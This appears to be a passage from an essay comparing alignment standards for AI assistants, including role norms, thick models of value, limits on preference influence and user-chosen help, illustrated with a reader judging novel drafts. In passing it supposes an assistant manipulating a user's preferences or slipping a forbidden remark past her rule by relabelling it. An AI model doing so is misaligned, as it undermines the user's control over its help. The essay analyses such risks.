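A theory that lists what is good for people, such as health and friendship, doesn't need an idealized version of Mira, but a theory based on desires usually does. Gabriel and colleagues advise developers to distinguish ideal preferences from revealed ones. They also suggest that an assistant could offer several plans with different trade-offs and let the user choose. This respects Mira's agency, but she still has to decide how to judge the drafts.

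### The norms of a good assistant

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems follow norms suited to their role instead of trying to match anyone's preferences. A good librarian can similarly help a reader choose a book without a theory of what would make the reader's life go well.

They accept informed preferences as a partial solution. If Mira changes her mind because she has learned something about the drafts, the assistant can reasonably aim at her later preference. But if her taste drifts, or she deliberately cultivates a new one, her later preference is no better informed than her earlier one. Serving whatever she wants at the moment may encourage a system to change what she wants. Combining her past, present and future preferences requires deciding how much weight to give each, which is also a problem for Nora's parliament.

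Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think much existing training already relies on role norms, although developers describe it as learning preferences. A rater who judges how well an answer follows instructions is applying a standard for that kind of answer, not reporting what she wants for her own life. Her ratings are evidence about that standard, much as a driving examiner's marks are evidence about what counts as good driving.

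For a general-purpose assistant, they suggest four norms:

- It doesn't assume that it knows what the user wants, or that a preference from one setting applies in another.
- When options are hard to compare, it helps the user make the most informed choice possible and stays neutral about which is best.
- It respects the values behind a request, and lets them change in acceptable ways without manipulating the user.
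- It respects other people's preferences and values, and may refuse to help harm them.

Mira's assistant would then describe the flaws in both drafts and ask whether originality matters to her. It could mention the bereaved reader as something to consider, but wouldn't press her to choose B. An observer could check much of this by reading the conversation, without knowing which draft a fully informed Mira would choose.

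The norms are least definite where Mira most needs them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to distinguish legitimate changes in values from illegitimate ones, and they leave the standard for society to decide. Kazeev and Phan object that people with bad values may negotiate norms that endorse those values. The proposal also keeps some idealization. When an angry user wants to hurt someone, a good assistant might dissuade him from acting against his "better nature", so somebody has to decide which of his motives belong to it. And even if the assistant behaves perfectly and Mira then chooses B, the developer still has to decide what to infer from her choice about the next book.

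### Recording reasons as well as rankings

Two readers might both rank B above A, one because she cares about stories that treat grief honestly and the other because her friends would laugh at A. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that rankings mix people's values with impulses and social pressure, and can't represent reasons. It adds that purifying preferences doesn't solve this, because a preference ordering can't settle what counts as full information, so the method depends on norms from elsewhere.

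One proposal is to use *thick models of value*, which specify what can count as a value and how values support or correct one another, without specifying which values people should hold. Klingefjord and colleagues developed one existing method, moral graph elicitation. A language model interviews people about a difficult choice, such as what a chatbot should say to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to when choosing, and leaves out considerations that matter to them only as a means to something else. Some participants first wanted the chatbot to cite the Bible against abortion, but later mentioned opportunities for the girl to consult mentors with more life experience.

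Participants then judge whether someone would become wiser by following one value instead of another in that situation. Researchers combine these judgments into a network and use it to find the values the group considers wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value had not won. This is encouraging evidence that people accept the method, but people can consider a procedure fair even when it gives a wrong answer.

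An interviewer might learn that Mira cares whether an author keeps their promises to the reader. That would explain why a contradiction between chapters bothers her but a lying narrator doesn't, and could guide judgments about books she hasn't seen. Edelman and colleagues describe similar progress when two values conflict, where respect for the person one is talking to can explain when honesty should come before tact and when it shouldn't. Mira could also read the interviewer's summary and object that the interviewer had misunderstood her, which is much harder to do with a reward model's score.

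Edelman and colleagues list tastes, along with fads and addictions, among the things a model should distinguish from values, which is a problem for this use. Someone choosing a fantasy novel may want the system to serve her love of dragons, even if it isn't part of any deeper commitment. The interview is also a form of help, and its questions may give people some of the standards it records, as in the study of respectful apple-picking. Edelman and colleagues leave open how to tell genuine help with moral thinking from subtle manipulation. They distinguish a real change of values from drift partly by what a person would endorse after further reflection, so they too appeal to an idealized user.

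### Limits on influence

In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran object that Edelman and colleagues describe what coherent values should look like but provide no mechanism for producing them. Their own proposal starts from the layers of a person's preferences, which include momentary wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and general values. Since interaction can change every layer and none is clearly authoritative, they would limit how a system may change a person while it tries to improve her wellbeing. They suggest five constraints:

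- The system should not create too much conflict between the layers.
- The person should endorse the result when she looks back on it.
- The system's influence on her preferences should stay within a limit.
- Factual errors behind her preferences should not grow, on average.
- When the system is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

To measure influence, Kanwal and Tran compare the person's expected preferences at time t with those she would have under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. If Δ(t) is the distance between them, the constraint is

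> Δ(t) ≤ δ at every time t, and Σ Δ(t) ≤ B,

where δ is the largest gap allowed at any time and B is the total allowed over the whole interaction.

One example is the talk that moved Mira's weights for consistency and originality from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.2 and 0.8. If her weights would have stayed the same under the baseline, and we measure distance by adding up the changes in the two weights, the talk produces a gap of 0.8. If δ were 0.5, the assistant could lower the weight on consistency only to 0.35, and A would still win on her original scores, by 6.7 to 6.65. Telling her about the contradiction makes her beliefs more accurate without changing her weights, so it uses none of the allowance. The constraints therefore distinguish two conversations that gave the developer the same label, "B". The limit on the total also restricts small changes that last. A gap of 0.1 that persists through ten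 books uses 1.0 of the total allowance B, even if the assistant never mentions originality again.

The answer depends heavily on the baseline. If Mira's book club would have moved her weights to 0.3 and 0.7 anyway, the same talk produces a gap of only 0.2. Kanwal and Tran suggest that a human tutor might be the right baseline in education, but they leave the choice open. The developer also has to infer Mira's weights, for instance from her verdict on the repaired version of A.

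Requiring later endorsement still idealizes the user slightly, because it gives her final preferences authority over her earlier ones. An assistant that made Mira love originality would easily pass that test. Limits on influence would restrain such an assistant, but they could also protect preferences that need to change, such as those of someone with an addiction. Kanwal and Tran accept that their framework needs further judgments about which changes are improvements. They also discuss a stricter rule from Carroll and colleagues, which allows only policies that are at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences the person might have. Inaction always passes, so Mira's assistant might have to keep silent under that rule.

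### Letting the user choose the help

Mira could set her own constraints instead of using the ones Kanwal and Tran chose. Before she hears any remarks, the developer could give her a list of the kinds of help and ask which may change her verdict. She might allow corrections of fact, exclude critics' opinions, and ask to hear about other readers only when the book is a present. The assistant would then withhold whatever she excluded.

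This relies on the developer's actual permission instead of a guess about what she would have permitted. It also lets users differ, since another reader might be glad to have critics educate his taste. The conversation log would show whether the assistant had made an excluded kind of remark. Omissions of things she wanted to hear would be harder to notice, so someone else would have to check for them.

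Even so, the developer has to write the list, and the assistant has to sort its remarks. The remark about the similar plot could count as a correction or as a new criterion, so an assistant could get it past Mira's rule by calling it a correction.

Mira's choice of rule may also rest on a mistake. Suppose she excludes critics because she thinks they are snobs, but doesn't realize that she has agreed with one of them about almost every book for ten years. If her rule counts only when she would choose it with better information, someone has to decide which information would make that choice better. She could decide that herself, but the same question would arise about that decision, and so on without end. If her rule never has to be informed, her false belief about critics affects all her later verdicts.

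One way to stop the regress is to test a rule by its own terms. The assistant helps Mira evaluate her rule, using only the kinds of help the rule allows, and sees whether she keeps it. But a rule that forbids all help passes automatically, because the assistant may not tell her anything against it. A rule that lets critics influence her may pass because the critics persuade her to keep it. The test is also open to Carlsmith's doubts about idealized selves that approve of the process that created them.

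A practice round would be more useful. Mira could judge a few pairs of drafts that she doesn't care about, receive a different kind of help with each, and see how the help affected her verdicts before setting her rule. Somebody would still have to select the practice drafts, so her choice of rule would not be perfectly neutral. But she would know something about what she was permitting, and she could change the rule later. If she decided halfway through that she wanted to hear from the critics, the developer could follow her new instruction, because she would have given it before knowing what they thought of these drafts.

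The regress then ends in an actual choice that might be wrong. People accept that risk when they choose a doctor without first studying medicine, and it seems acceptable when choosing a novel, where a bad rule leaves Mira with one disappointing book. It is less acceptable for Nora's choice between the convent and the farm. If she allows an assistant to change her values, she can't know in advance what changes she has allowed, and practicing on small decisions would hardly prepare her for them.

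| Standard | Who sets it | How an error would show | Idealization that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and honesty | developers, with the user's goal as the measure of success | failed forecasts or bad outcomes | what people want from AI on reflection |
| Wellbeing | whoever chooses the theory and the measures | the user's life goes worse on those measures | none on a fixed list of goods; ideal preferences on many desire theories |
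| Role norms | society, by agreement | the assistant breaks an agreed norm | the user's "better nature" |
| Thick models of value | the user, within a structure that researchers design | the user rejects the record of her values | what she would endorse on reflection |
| Limits on influence | designers | her preferences move further than the limit allows | her later endorsement |
| User-chosen help | the user, from a list that developers write | the log contains help she excluded | whatever she chooses, plus any test her choice must pass |

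A developer can combine some of these standards. Accuracy can determine what Mira's assistant may claim, while her own rule determines which true claims it makes to her. Other standards conflict. If Mira would never notice the contradiction in A, concern for her enjoyment may favor silence, while the norms of a good assistant favor telling her. Her rule could settle that conflict for the books she reads herself, but not for the next reader, who never had the chance to choose a rule.
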